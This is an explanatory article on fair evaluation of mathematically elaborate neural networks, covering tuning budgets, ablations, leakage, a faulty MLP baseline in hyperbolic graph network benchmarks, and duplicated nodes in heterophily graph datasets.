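# Testing Mathematically Elaborate Neural Networks Against Simple Baselines

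## What counts as a fair test of a mathematical architecture

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Before training, the designer fixes the *architecture*, which specifies the network's operations, their order, and the weights each one uses. A convolutional network for images, for example, slides one small filter across the whole picture. Many architectures come from trial and error. Others start from mathematics, such as curved geometry, symmetry groups or quantum circuits. The designer proves something about the mathematics and then builds a network around it.

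A paper about such a network usually contains a theorem, a description of the network, and a table in which it scores higher than older models. It is tempting to read the table as a test of the theorem. But there are three claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

- The mathematics is correct. A proof settles this, and no benchmark score bears on it.
- The trained network uses the mathematics. Training can set the weights so that an elaborate layer does next to nothing, for instance by shrinking its output towards zero. Only an experiment on the trained network can tell.
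- The network is better because of the mathematics. This takes a comparison with a network that lacks the structure and is otherwise just as well made.

A method can work well even if the proof published with it is wrong. Adam is a very widely used optimizer, meaning a rule for how far each training step moves each weight. The paper that introduced it included a convergence theorem for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The proof also turned out to be wrong, as Lipton and Steinhardt point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), yet Adam still works well. A theorem can also be correct but have no bearing on the score, which is probably harder to spot.

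### Terms

Any help an architecture gives comes from its *inductive bias*, an assumption built into a model that makes it favour some solutions before it sees data. For example, the sliding filter in a convolutional network builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right.

To find out whether a bias is worth having, researchers compare the model with a *baseline*, a simpler model that does the same job. *Strong Baselines for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Mohammed, Shi and Lin, 2017) describes a baseline for factual questions that uses no neural network, only a classical word tagger and a logistic regression on word counts. It answered 67.3% of questions correctly, compared with 74.9% for the paper's best basic neural network and 62.7% for the neural system released with the dataset. The simplest neural baseline is an *MLP*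 (multi-layer perceptron), a fully connected network that might take ten blood measurements and output a diagnosis. For linked data, the baseline is often a *graph neural network*, which updates each node of a graph using messages from its neighbours and might predict a paper's subject from the papers it cites.

Every model also has settings, or hyperparameters, that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. Tuning is the search for good settings, and the *tuning budget* is the number of settings tried or the compute spent trying them. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, ran about 1,500 tuning trials on a single four-layer language model. A *tuned baseline* gets the same search, training and care as the new model. Melis and colleagues, for example, ran the same automatic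 tuner on an old design and two newer ones.

A *seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. Mohammed and colleagues trained one component with 50 seeds and reported an average score of 82.3, with a range of 82.0 to 82.5.

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a model to see what changes, and it comes in two forms that answer different questions. In a *frozen ablation* the experimenter alters an already trained model and leaves its other weights fixed, for example by setting one layer's output to zero and measuring again. In a *retrained ablation* the altered model trains again from scratch. Melis and colleagues did this with a feature called shared embeddings, where a language model uses the same word vectors for reading and for predicting. Without it, their 10-million-weight model went from a perplexity of 59.6 to 65.2.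 (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.)

A trained network's weights were learned with every part in place, so removing a part can wreck the network even if a new one would have learned to do without it. A frozen ablation, which removes a structure without retraining, is therefore evidence about whether the trained network relies on that structure, but it provides little evidence about whether the structure made the network better. Testing that requires retraining the network without the structure.

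A *matched control* is a comparison model with the same parameter count, compute, data and tuning budget as the model being tested, but without the structure in question. For example, an experimenter might replace a symmetry-preserving layer with an ordinary layer that has the same number of weights. A *random control* keeps the structure's form but replaces its learned content with random or shuffled values, such as a table of word vectors shuffled so that every word gets another word's vector. If the score doesn't change, it didn't depend on the learned content.

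The last term, *leakage*, means that information about the test answers reaches the model during training or model selection. Training forty models and keeping the one that scores best on the test set is leakage, even if no model trains on a test example.

### How unequal tuning makes a false gain

Suppose two architectures are equally good, in that the scores of randomly chosen settings follow the same normal distribution for both, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If F(v) is the chance that a single try scores at most v, then the chance that the best of n independent tries scores at most v is F(v)ⁿ. The average best score therefore rises with n, although the architecture has not changed.

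The size of the effect follows from a standard table. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n normal draws as 3.078 standard deviations for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the expected highest draw is half that gap above the mean.

| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
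|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If researchers try a hundred settings for a new architecture and ten for the baseline, the new architecture scores 0.97 points higher on average. If they run the baseline only once, with settings no better for the task than randomly chosen ones, the average gap is about 2.5 points. Many published improvements are about that large.

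The winning model may well be a point better on fresh data too, because its settings are better, but it would be a mistake to credit the architecture for that gain. The numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because real scores have ceilings and long lower tails, and a good tuner does not choose settings at random.

More seeds do not fix this, because running the two winners on twenty seeds each only gives a precise estimate of an unfair difference. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores varied between settings and between seeds for ten algorithms that learn to act from recorded behaviour. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, though among the best quarter of settings the two kinds of variation were about equal. Tuning also changed the ranking of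 the algorithms. On Atari games, the overall leader was one of the simplest methods in the study, which just imitates the better part of the recorded play.

On continuous-control tasks such as robot movement, Omi and colleagues got most of the improvement in the best score from the first 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Which model scores higher may sometimes depend on the tuning budget. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tuned a logistic regression and a convolutional network on a five-way sentiment task, with 50 random trials each. The logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the convolutional network overtook it with more. They recommend publishing the whole curve of expected best score against budget, which requires no extra trials.

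### Two fields that retuned the baseline

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, with two newer designs for language modelling, the recurrent highway network and a cell discovered by an automated search. On a standard corpus of news text, the published perplexities at around 24 million weights were 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for the discovered cell, compared with 78.4 for an LSTM of that size from 2014. When Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of weights and the same tuner, the LSTM reached 58.3, the discovered cell 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Even an LSTM with 10 million weights reached 59.6.

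Melis and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs at about 0.4 and treated a gap of 1.0 as robust, so the LSTM's lead is real but not large. The highway network gained much less from the retuning than the LSTM did. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they prefer the explanation that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the baseline, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. That explanation seems right, and it means researchers can report a false gain without acting in bad faith.

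Eight years later the same thing happened with optimizers, where the logic of the comparison is the same as for architectures. Several papers claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a training recipe that many of those papers had used for AdamW and changed only the learning rate. That alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. None of the ten alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters they were at most about 1.1 times as fast.

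A fair test tunes each method separately, because the best settings differ between methods. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value handicaps one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that should be tuned for a strong AdamW baseline, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for the baseline and the method tested against it. Equal budgets can still favor one method, since some methods need tuning more than others. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole rather than handling every weight separately as AdamW does, benefited substantially more from tuning on each task than an Adam variant did. A small budget can therefore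 hide a real advantage of the more elaborate method.

Some of the advantage was real. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, optimizers that work on whole matrices fairly consistently beat those that work weight by weight on models under about half a billion parameters. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports a modified Muon that keeps a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for plain Muon. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because both runs used settings picked by hand.

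### Leakage and uneven compute

The two sides of a comparison can differ in more than tuning. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program, Orcetra, which searches for a good model for any table of data. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had beaten two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. The head-to-head result against FLAML had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

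There were two main faults. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the best, which is leakage. It also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds where AutoGluon took 62. Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins there fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over either rival was no longer distinguishable from chance. The tiny p-value had not guarded against these faults, because a bias in the same direction on every dataset looks the same as a consistent improvement.

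It is more surprising that choosing on the test set accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop, while unequal compute accounted for most of the rest. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, less than the upper bound of 1.30 points from a simple best-of-n formula based on the noise in one model's test accuracy. All the candidates are tested on the same rows, so an easy or hard draw raises or lowers their scores together, and picking the highest score gains nothing from that shared variation. It is therefore safer to use the best-of-n formula as a warning about small margins than to subtract its estimate from them.

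### Lipton and Steinhardt's diagnosis

Lipton and Steinhardt described the wider habit in 2018, and two of their four complaints apply directly to mathematical architectures.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" criticizes papers that fail to identify where a gain comes from. Researchers propose several changes at once and skip the ablations, leaving readers to believe that every change was necessary when perhaps only one was. The LSTM study is among the paper's examples. The paper attributes the problem in part to reviewers, who reward technical novelty, which a more thorough search of the settings does not seem to offer. It suggests that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A simple idea that works, reported with two that failed, ought to count for more than three ideas combined to produce the same gain.

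Lipton and Steinhardt's other complaint is "mathiness", a term they take from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses without clarifying and is so loosely connected to the prose that neither supports the other. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not defending it. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm the paper proposed. Such a theorem can be true, but readers treat it as support for an empirical claim it does not address.

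Lipton and Steinhardt's evidence is a set of examples, many of them deliberately drawn from their own papers and from well-established groups. The examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Counts exist for some fields. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) cites a survey in which 5% of 229 software-engineering papers on language models included a simpler approach. Lipton and Steinhardt also take the case against strictness seriously. The paper behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition introduced several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so large and the experiments so expensive that waiting might not have been worth it. They add that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that error analysis and checks across settings and datasets can also help.

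For AI safety researchers, a wrong attribution has consequences beyond a mistaken leaderboard, because people sometimes choose a structure for its promised transparency or reliability and then rely on that promise. For example, a network might include a human-readable component so that inspectors can see why the system acts as it does. If the trained network computes its decisions along some other path, what the inspectors read has no influence on the system's behavior, and they will not discover this from a good benchmark score. Lipton and Steinhardt tell authors to ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. People have even more reason to ask this when they plan to trust a model for a property that its mathematics supposedly provides.

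## Hyperbolic graph networks and a faulty baseline

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, which gives it much more room at a given distance from a point than flat (Euclidean) space. A circle of radius r has circumference 2πr in the flat plane and 2π sinh r in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, where it grows exponentially with r. At radius 5, the circumference is about 31 in the flat plane and 466 in the hyperbolic plane.

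Trees grow exponentially too. If every node has b children, there are bʰ nodes at depth h. Suppose we place the nodes so that their distance from the root is proportional to their depth and no two are closer than some fixed gap. As Alvarado (2026) explains in the survey *What Survives Composition?*, a flat ball in d dimensions has room for only about hᵈ of them, so a deep enough tree will not fit. Hyperbolic space has enough room even in two dimensions, though the coordinates may need more bits as the tree gets deeper.

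### The three-leaf star

The smallest example is a star, with a centre joined to three leaves by edges of length r. The path between two leaves runs through the centre, so their distance in the tree is 2r. In the flat plane, the best arrangement puts the edges 120 degrees apart, which places the leaves √3·r, or about 1.73r, from each other. Adding dimensions to the flat space doesn't help, because two leaves are 2r apart only if they are directly opposite each other across the centre, and three leaves cannot all be opposite one another.

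In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, two points at distance r from the centre and at an angle θ to each other are a distance d apart, where

cosh d = cosh² r − sinh² r · cos θ.

The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so cosh d = cosh² r + ½ sinh² r. For r = 1 this gives d ≈ 1.79, and for r = 5 it gives d ≈ 9.71, or 1.94r. For large r, d is close to 2r − 0.29, so d/r approaches the tree's value of 2.

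Sarkar proved in 2011 that any finite tree can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane with as little distortion as one likes, provided its edges are long enough relative to the curvature. A network that keeps all its points near the origin uses an almost flat part of the space, whatever curvature its designer chose.

### From nodes to features

*Hyperbolic Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Chami, Ying and colleagues, introduced HGCN, one of the first graph neural networks to work in hyperbolic space. In the data such networks use, each node comes with a list of numbers, its features. For an airport these might be longitude, latitude, altitude and the country's GDP. The usual first step, according to the review *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks* by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), is to move the features into curved space with the exponential map. At curvature −1 the map is

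x ↦ (cosh‖x‖, sinh‖x‖ · x/‖x‖).

The map sends x to the point at distance ‖x‖ from the origin in the direction of x. It uses only the node's own features and does not use the edges.

Sarkar's theorem shows that someone who knows the tree can position its nodes so that the distances between them closely match those in the tree. The exponential map instead positions nodes by their features, so two airports with similar features land close together even if they are many flights apart. Katsman and Gilbert (2024) make this objection in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, and add that nobody had defined what it would mean for features to be hyperbolic. Later layers could still learn to arrange the nodes well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

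The curvature may also have little effect inside the network. Many designs use a logarithmic map to move points into the flat tangent space at the origin, do their arithmetic there, and return with the exponential map. If every layer uses the same origin and curvature, the exponential map at the end of one layer and the logarithmic map at the start of the next cancel exactly. Alvarado points out that a hyperbolic distance in the training objective can still affect what the network learns. HyboNet, a later design, avoids the cancellation by averaging neighbours in the curved space.

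### Two lines of code

Chami and colleagues reported that on the most tree-like graphs, HGCN had lower error than the best deep baselines, by an average of 45.4% in link prediction (deciding whether two nodes are connected) and 12.3% in node classification. One of these graphs was Disease, a simulated epidemic in which each node is a person. The features indicate how susceptible the person is, and the label records whether they were infected.

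Katsman and Gilbert found two lines in the published code that forced the MLP baseline's features into the unit ball. They suspect the lines were left over from code for the Poincaré ball, which represents hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball. Hyperbolic distances grow without limit towards the edge of that ball, so staying inside it doesn't limit a hyperbolic model. But in a flat unit ball no two nodes can be more than 2 apart, which restricts the link predictor because it works from distances.

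Katsman and Gilbert removed the two lines, changed a third line to keep the link predictor numerically stable, and tuned the MLP. The table reports link prediction as ROC AUC, the percentage chance that a real edge scores higher than a non-edge (random guessing gives 50). It reports node classification as F1, which combines precision and recall. The last column shows results for a hyperbolic residual network from 2023.

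| Task | MLP as published | MLP repaired | HGCN | HyboNet | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, links | 72.6 | 98.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Disease, nodes | 28.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Airport, links | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Airport, nodes | 68.6 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 97.4 |

On the Disease-M variant, repairing the MLP raised its link-prediction score from 55.3 to 99.1, compared with 78.1 for HGCN. The MLP does not use the graph, so these link-prediction tasks could not have shown that curved space helps, or even that the graph helps. Node classification on Disease is the exception, because the repaired MLP beat HGCN there but scored about 16 points below HyboNet.

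Only the MLP's scores were new. The other scores, including those of the flat graph networks, came from earlier papers. The study therefore shows that the benchmark was too easy, not that flat models are better in general.

The fault spread because later researchers built on the same repository. Katsman and Gilbert name three papers that did so. Katsman co-wrote two of them, including the one behind the residual network in the table. As far as they know, nobody had noticed the problem. They think undertuned baselines are more typical than outright bugs. On a knowledge graph of word relations, tuning raised the best flat model's ranking score from 0.463 to 0.466, compared with 0.472 for the best hyperbolic model. This closes about a third of the gap, which they describe as narrowing it considerably.

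Something very similar had already happened with an influential 2017 result by Nickel and Kiela, who placed the nouns of the WordNet dictionary in hyperbolic space. In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) reran the flat baseline with 50 dimensions. It scored 88.9 on reconstructing the hierarchy, compared with 14 in the original paper and 89.3 for the hyperbolic version. When they constrained the flat vectors to the unit ball, the score dropped to 10.6. Nickel and Kiela attributed the low original score to a regularization method but did not confirm that it was this constraint. With 20 dimensions, the hyperbolic version did have a very large advantage, scoring 89.1 against 11.2.

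### Delta-hyperbolicity

Researchers usually decide whether a graph suits curved space by computing its Gromov δ-hyperbolicity. Four nodes can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the two within-pair distances gives one sum for each split. The δ of the four nodes is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums, and the δ of the graph is the highest value over all sets of four nodes. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ = 0. In a square, each pair of opposite sides gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the diagonals give 2 + 2 = 4, so δ = 1. A 50-by-50 grid has δ = 49.

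δ describes the graph, but a dataset also has features and labels. Disease has the lowest possible δ, but an MLP can predict its links from the features alone. δ is also coarse. For example, a row of nodes joined end to end is a tree with δ = 0, yet it fits perfectly on a flat line. Katsman and Gilbert suggest Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which gives each edge a value by comparing the neighbourhoods at its two ends, although it doesn't account for features either.

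Some of the published values were also wrong. In *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*, the most thorough follow-up, Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026) computed δ exactly instead of sampling sets of four nodes. The value rose from 1 to 2 for Airport and from 3.5 to 4.5 for PubMed, a citation network, but fell from 11 to 4 for Cora, another citation network. Because δ is set by the worst set of four, sampling can underestimate it but not overestimate it, so sampling does not explain the old value for Cora. Chami and colleagues had used Cora as their example of a graph too flat for HGCN to help, but by the exact values it is slightly more tree-like than PubMed.

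### A benchmark that needs the graph

Katsman and Gilbert propose a family of artificial trees in which the experimenter controls how much the features reveal about the graph. The root gets a random vector of 1,000 numbers, and every other node gets

x = γ · x(parent) + fresh random noise.

The main example, Tree1111, has ten children per node and three levels below the root, for a total of 1,111 nodes. At γ = 0, where the features contain no information about the tree, the MLP scored 54.4 on link prediction, GCN (a standard flat graph network) scored 55.5 and HyboNet scored 68.4. Once γ reached 0.4, the MLP solved the task without the graph.

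Katsman and Gilbert take Tree1111 as a case where hyperbolic treatment helps. But HyboNet differs from GCN in more than curvature, for instance in how it weights neighbours. When Naddeo and colleagues reran the benchmark with more models, GAT, a flat graph network with attention, was among the best, so curvature is not necessary for doing well on Tree1111. They explain GAT's result by saying that attention can tell neighbours apart because the node features are random vectors of 1,000 numbers, which are nearly perpendicular to each other. Katsman and Gilbert had argued that with such features GAT would use the graph no better than GCN does, but their analysis covered only an untrained layer.

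### Retuning everything

Naddeo and colleagues also reran the standard benchmarks, giving each model the same tuning budget of 1,000 random settings per dataset and task. They tested the best setting on ten different splits of the data. They also corrected errors in how the data was split. The old code for Disease put about 72% of the nodes in the training set instead of the stated 30%, and balanced the two classes in the test set although only a fifth of the nodes belong to the smaller class. On Airport, the same code leaked validation and test labels into training, which probably inflated the node-classification scores in the earlier table.

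| Task | MLP | GCN | GAT | HGCN | HyboNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, links | 98.4 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Airport, links | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Disease, nodes | 48.6 | 89.5 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Airport, nodes | 88.8 | 92.5 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Cora, nodes | 55.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |

The Disease exception mostly disappears here. The graph clearly matters for classifying its nodes, since the MLP does badly, but a flat graph network does about as well as a hyperbolic one. *DeepHGCN* (2023) had hinted at this by reporting almost 99% validation accuracy on the task for GCNII, a deep flat network. With a split close to the old one, HyboNet scored 94.4 and a flat copy of it scored 89.2. With the corrected split, both scored 90.5. Naddeo and colleagues think the old lead came from having very few training examples of the smaller class, so curvature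 may be a useful inductive bias when labels are scarce, which would be worth testing directly.

In link prediction, the hyperbolic networks beat the flat graph networks on the two most tree-like datasets. On Disease, HyboNet scored 98.0, while its flat copy, the obvious matched control, scored only 79.8. Curvature can't explain most of that gap, because ordinary flat networks such as GAT did far better than the flat copy. A design made for curved space may work badly when flattened, so the 4.7 points between HyboNet and GAT are a better estimate of the benefit of curvature.

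Even those 4.7 points depend on how the model predicts links. All the networks in the table score a pair of nodes by the distance between their vectors. When Naddeo and colleagues instead fed both vectors into a small MLP, GCN rose to 98.0 and HyboNet fell to 95.1.

Naddeo and colleagues argue that what matters is whether preserving the tree's distances improves performance on the task. Connected nodes are 1 step apart, and all other pairs are at least 2 apart. If an embedding's largest stretch factor is less than twice its smallest, some cut-off distance separates every edge from every non-edge. But classification only requires the classes to be separable, which a network can achieve without preserving most distances.

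Their cleanest evidence comes from an artificial task, predicting the distance between pairs of nodes in a 781-node tree. With 8 dimensions, HyboNet's error was 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the best flat model. With 128 dimensions, GCN and GAT matched HyboNet, though HGCN still did better than all three. When they shuffled the target distances, every model did equally badly, although the tree and its δ were unchanged. On a square grid, the flat models did best, and HGCN, which learns its curvature, learned one close to zero.

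Hyperbolic models also perform better when the features are poor. With heavy noise added to the Disease features, HGCN scored 83.6 on link prediction, while GCN fell to 64.7 and the MLP to 57.3. The scores without added noise in that experiment were lower than in the main comparison (89.0 for the MLP), so the size of the gap may not be the same there.

Other recent papers still credit curvature more freely. *GGBall* (2025) compares a hyperbolic model that generates graphs with a flat version that has the same architecture and training procedure. On one dataset, the flat version's error in reproducing small patterns of connections was 0.76, against 0.0005 for the hyperbolic model. The gap is large, but using the same training procedure doesn't ensure that the flat version was well tuned, and the collapse of the flat HyboNet is a reason for caution. *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic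 Graph Learning* (2026) still uses δ as its guide and describes the gains on tree-like data as substantial. In one of its comparisons on such data, GCN scores 95.1% and two established hyperbolic models score 96.2% and 96.7%.

As of late 2026, the case for curved space is good when there are few dimensions and the model computes its answer directly from distances in a tree, and some evidence supports it when features are weak. Hyperbolic networks no longer have an advantage on the standard node-classification benchmarks. Naddeo and colleagues recommend them for link prediction on tree-like graphs, but in their own results an MLP does at least as well on Disease and nearly as well on Airport. They acknowledge that both datasets are partly saturated and that wider tests on real data will need new benchmarks.

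## Graph networks for dissimilar neighbours and duplicated test data

The case for hyperbolic networks weakened when researchers repaired a baseline. In tests of graph networks designed for *heterophily*, the bigger fault was in the data. Heterophily means that linked nodes tend to have different labels, as in a payment network where fraudsters often deal with honest customers. The opposite is *homophily*, as when papers mostly cite papers on their own subject.

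### Averaging over unlike neighbours

A standard graph network such as GCN replaces each node's features with roughly the average of its own and its neighbours'. Under homophily, this reduces noise because most of the averaged nodes belong to the same class. *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual worry about heterophily, which is that averaging mixes the classes until the network can't tell them apart.

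Suppose nodes in class A have the feature +1, nodes in class B have −1, and every node has four neighbours, two from each class. The neighbours' features cancel, so averaging a node's feature with theirs gives +0.2 for an A node and −0.2 for a B node. This shrinks the gap between the classes from 2 to 0.4.

But if all four neighbours are in the opposite class, an A node gets (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 and a B node gets +0.6. The signs have swapped, but the classes are still easy to separate. This is why GCN can do well on a graph where every link joins different classes, which Zhou and colleagues call a paradox. GCN's performance depends on how well the neighbours' labels predict the node's own label, and they can predict it well without matching it.

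Researchers nevertheless built many specialised networks for heterophily, using several ideas:

- **Keeping a node's own features apart.** H2GCN stores them separately from the neighbours' average, so that averaging can't wash them out. It also uses neighbours of neighbours.
- **Looking for similar nodes elsewhere.** Geom-GCN finds extra neighbours in a learned space, and GloGNN gathers information from the whole graph.
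- **Learning which classes link to which.** CPGNN learns a table of how compatible each pair of classes is.
- **Filtering by frequency.** The low-frequency part of a signal on a graph changes little between neighbours, and the high-frequency part changes a lot. Averaging mostly keeps the low frequencies, while FAGCN learns how to combine the two.

Sheaf networks, which learn linear maps along the edges, are another response to the same problem.

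### Copies in the test set

Most papers tested these networks on the same six graphs. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) examined those graphs in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*. Three come from university websites and have only 183 to 251 nodes. One of these, Texas, has a class with only one node.

Squirrel and Chameleon, the two datasets with the worst fault, are networks of Wikipedia articles. The features record which nouns appear in an article, and the task is to predict which of five bands its monthly traffic falls into. Platonov and colleagues noticed large groups of nodes with exactly the same traffic and links. In Squirrel, for instance, 48 nodes have a traffic figure of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. Duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes (57%) and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 (61%).

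Suppose five copies of an article all link to pages P, Q and R, and all are in the top traffic band. The standard splits put 48% of nodes in the training set, so two of the copies might be there and another in the test set. A model could then classify the test copy correctly by memorising the links and traffic band of the training copies.

1. The model receives each node's list of links, with a 1 for every page the node links to and a 0 for every other page.
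2. During training it sees two copies with P, Q and R switched on and the label "top band". It strengthens the connection from those three pages to that label.
3. The test copy has the same list, so the model gives the same answer, which is correct.

A lookup table would do just as well, because a test copy in a group of five duplicates has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.52⁴) of having a twin in training. Drawing new random splits doesn't help because, as *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) points out, the duplicates are in the graph itself.

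Platonov and colleagues tested 17 models on the original graphs and on versions without the duplicates. In the table, ResNet is a plain network that ignores the graph, and "ResNet + links" is the same network with each node's list of links as additional input. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, cleaned | Rank on Squirrel | Rank on Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
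| FSGNN (specialised) | 68.9 | 35.9 | 1 → 10 | 1 → 4 |
| ResNet + links | 65.5 | 38.4 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 12 |
| GloGNN (specialised) | 61.2 | 35.1 | 3 → 14 | 3 → 17 |
| FAGCN (specialised) | 47.6 | 41.1 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| JacobiConv (specialised) | 46.2 | 29.7 | 5 → 17 | 4 → 10 |
| GCN (standard) | 39.1 | 39.5 | 6 → 2 | 10 → 3 |
| ResNet | 33.9 | 36.6 | 12 → 7 | 12 → 14 |

The two ResNet rows are the clearest evidence. Adding the list of links nearly doubled ResNet's score on the original Squirrel graph and put it in second place, even though it has no message passing. On the cleaned graph, adding the list raised the score by less than two points. GCN gained nothing from the duplicates on Squirrel, probably because averaging the neighbours' features identifies a neighbourhood less exactly than a list of links does.

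The cleaned rankings are not very reliable either. Always guessing the largest class would score about 34% on the cleaned Squirrel, based on Platonov and colleagues' class counts, and the best model scores only about seven points higher. Scores also vary by around two points between splits. Removing the duplicates shows that the old rankings largely measured how well a model could exploit the copies, but it doesn't by itself show that standard networks are better, since FAGCN, a specialised network, came first on both cleaned graphs.

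### Five replacement graphs

Platonov and colleagues therefore collected five larger graphs, which later work uses widely:

- **Roman-Empire** is the text of Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire. Each of the 22,662 nodes is a word, linked to the words next to it and to those it depends on grammatically. The task is to predict its syntactic role, out of 18.
- **Amazon-Ratings** links 24,492 products that people often buy together. The task is to predict the average rating, in five classes.
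- **Minesweeper** is an artificial 100-by-100 grid in which each cell touches up to eight others and 20% of cells hold mines. The features give the number of neighbouring mines but are hidden for half the cells. The task is to find the mines.
- **Tolokers** links 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing platform who worked on the same task. The task is to predict who was banned.
- **Questions** links 48,921 users of a question-answering site when one answered the other. The task is to predict who stayed active, which 97% did.

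The table gives accuracy for the first two and ROC AUC for the other three.

| Graph | No graph (ResNet) | Best standard network | Best specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 65.9 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 45.9 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| Minesweeper | 50.9 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| Tolokers | 73.0 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Questions | 70.3 | 78.1 | 78.9 |

Standard networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places, and FSGNN took the other two. Comparison with ResNet, which uses only the node features, confirms that the graph helps on all five datasets. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) calls for every graph benchmark to report such a baseline.

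Platonov and colleagues modified the "standard" networks, adding a two-layer MLP after every averaging step, skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it) and normalisation, and found these additions important. They ran the specialised networks on their inventors' code and searched over learning rate and weight decay, but left most other settings at values chosen for Squirrel, the leaky dataset. The two groups were therefore not matched, and a specialised network with the same additions might do better, so the safer conclusion is that a well-built ordinary network is hard to beat.

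Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, reached a similar conclusion about graph transformers, which let distant nodes exchange information directly. They tuned three standard networks and the transformers over the same search space, and also tuned any settings specific to a transformer. The standard networks matched or beat the transformers on 17 of 18 graphs, seven of them heterophilous.

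One simple idea from the specialised networks, keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours', did improve results. When Platonov and colleagues made this change to GAT, a standard attention network, without adding the more elaborate machinery, its score on Roman-Empire rose from 80.9 to 88.8. It also gained on Amazon-Ratings and Minesweeper, but not noticeably on Tolokers or Questions.

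Papers on newer designs still claim a lead. *Neighbourhood Transformer* (2026) tests on ten graphs, including the five replacements, and reports the best results on eight. But the competing scores come from earlier papers and leaderboards, so the models may not have been tuned equally.

### The original graphs are still in use

Recent papers differ on whether to use the cleaned graphs. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) describes them as widely adopted, and *SpecValley* (2026) uses them in place of the originals. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) still uses the originals but warns about the duplicates.

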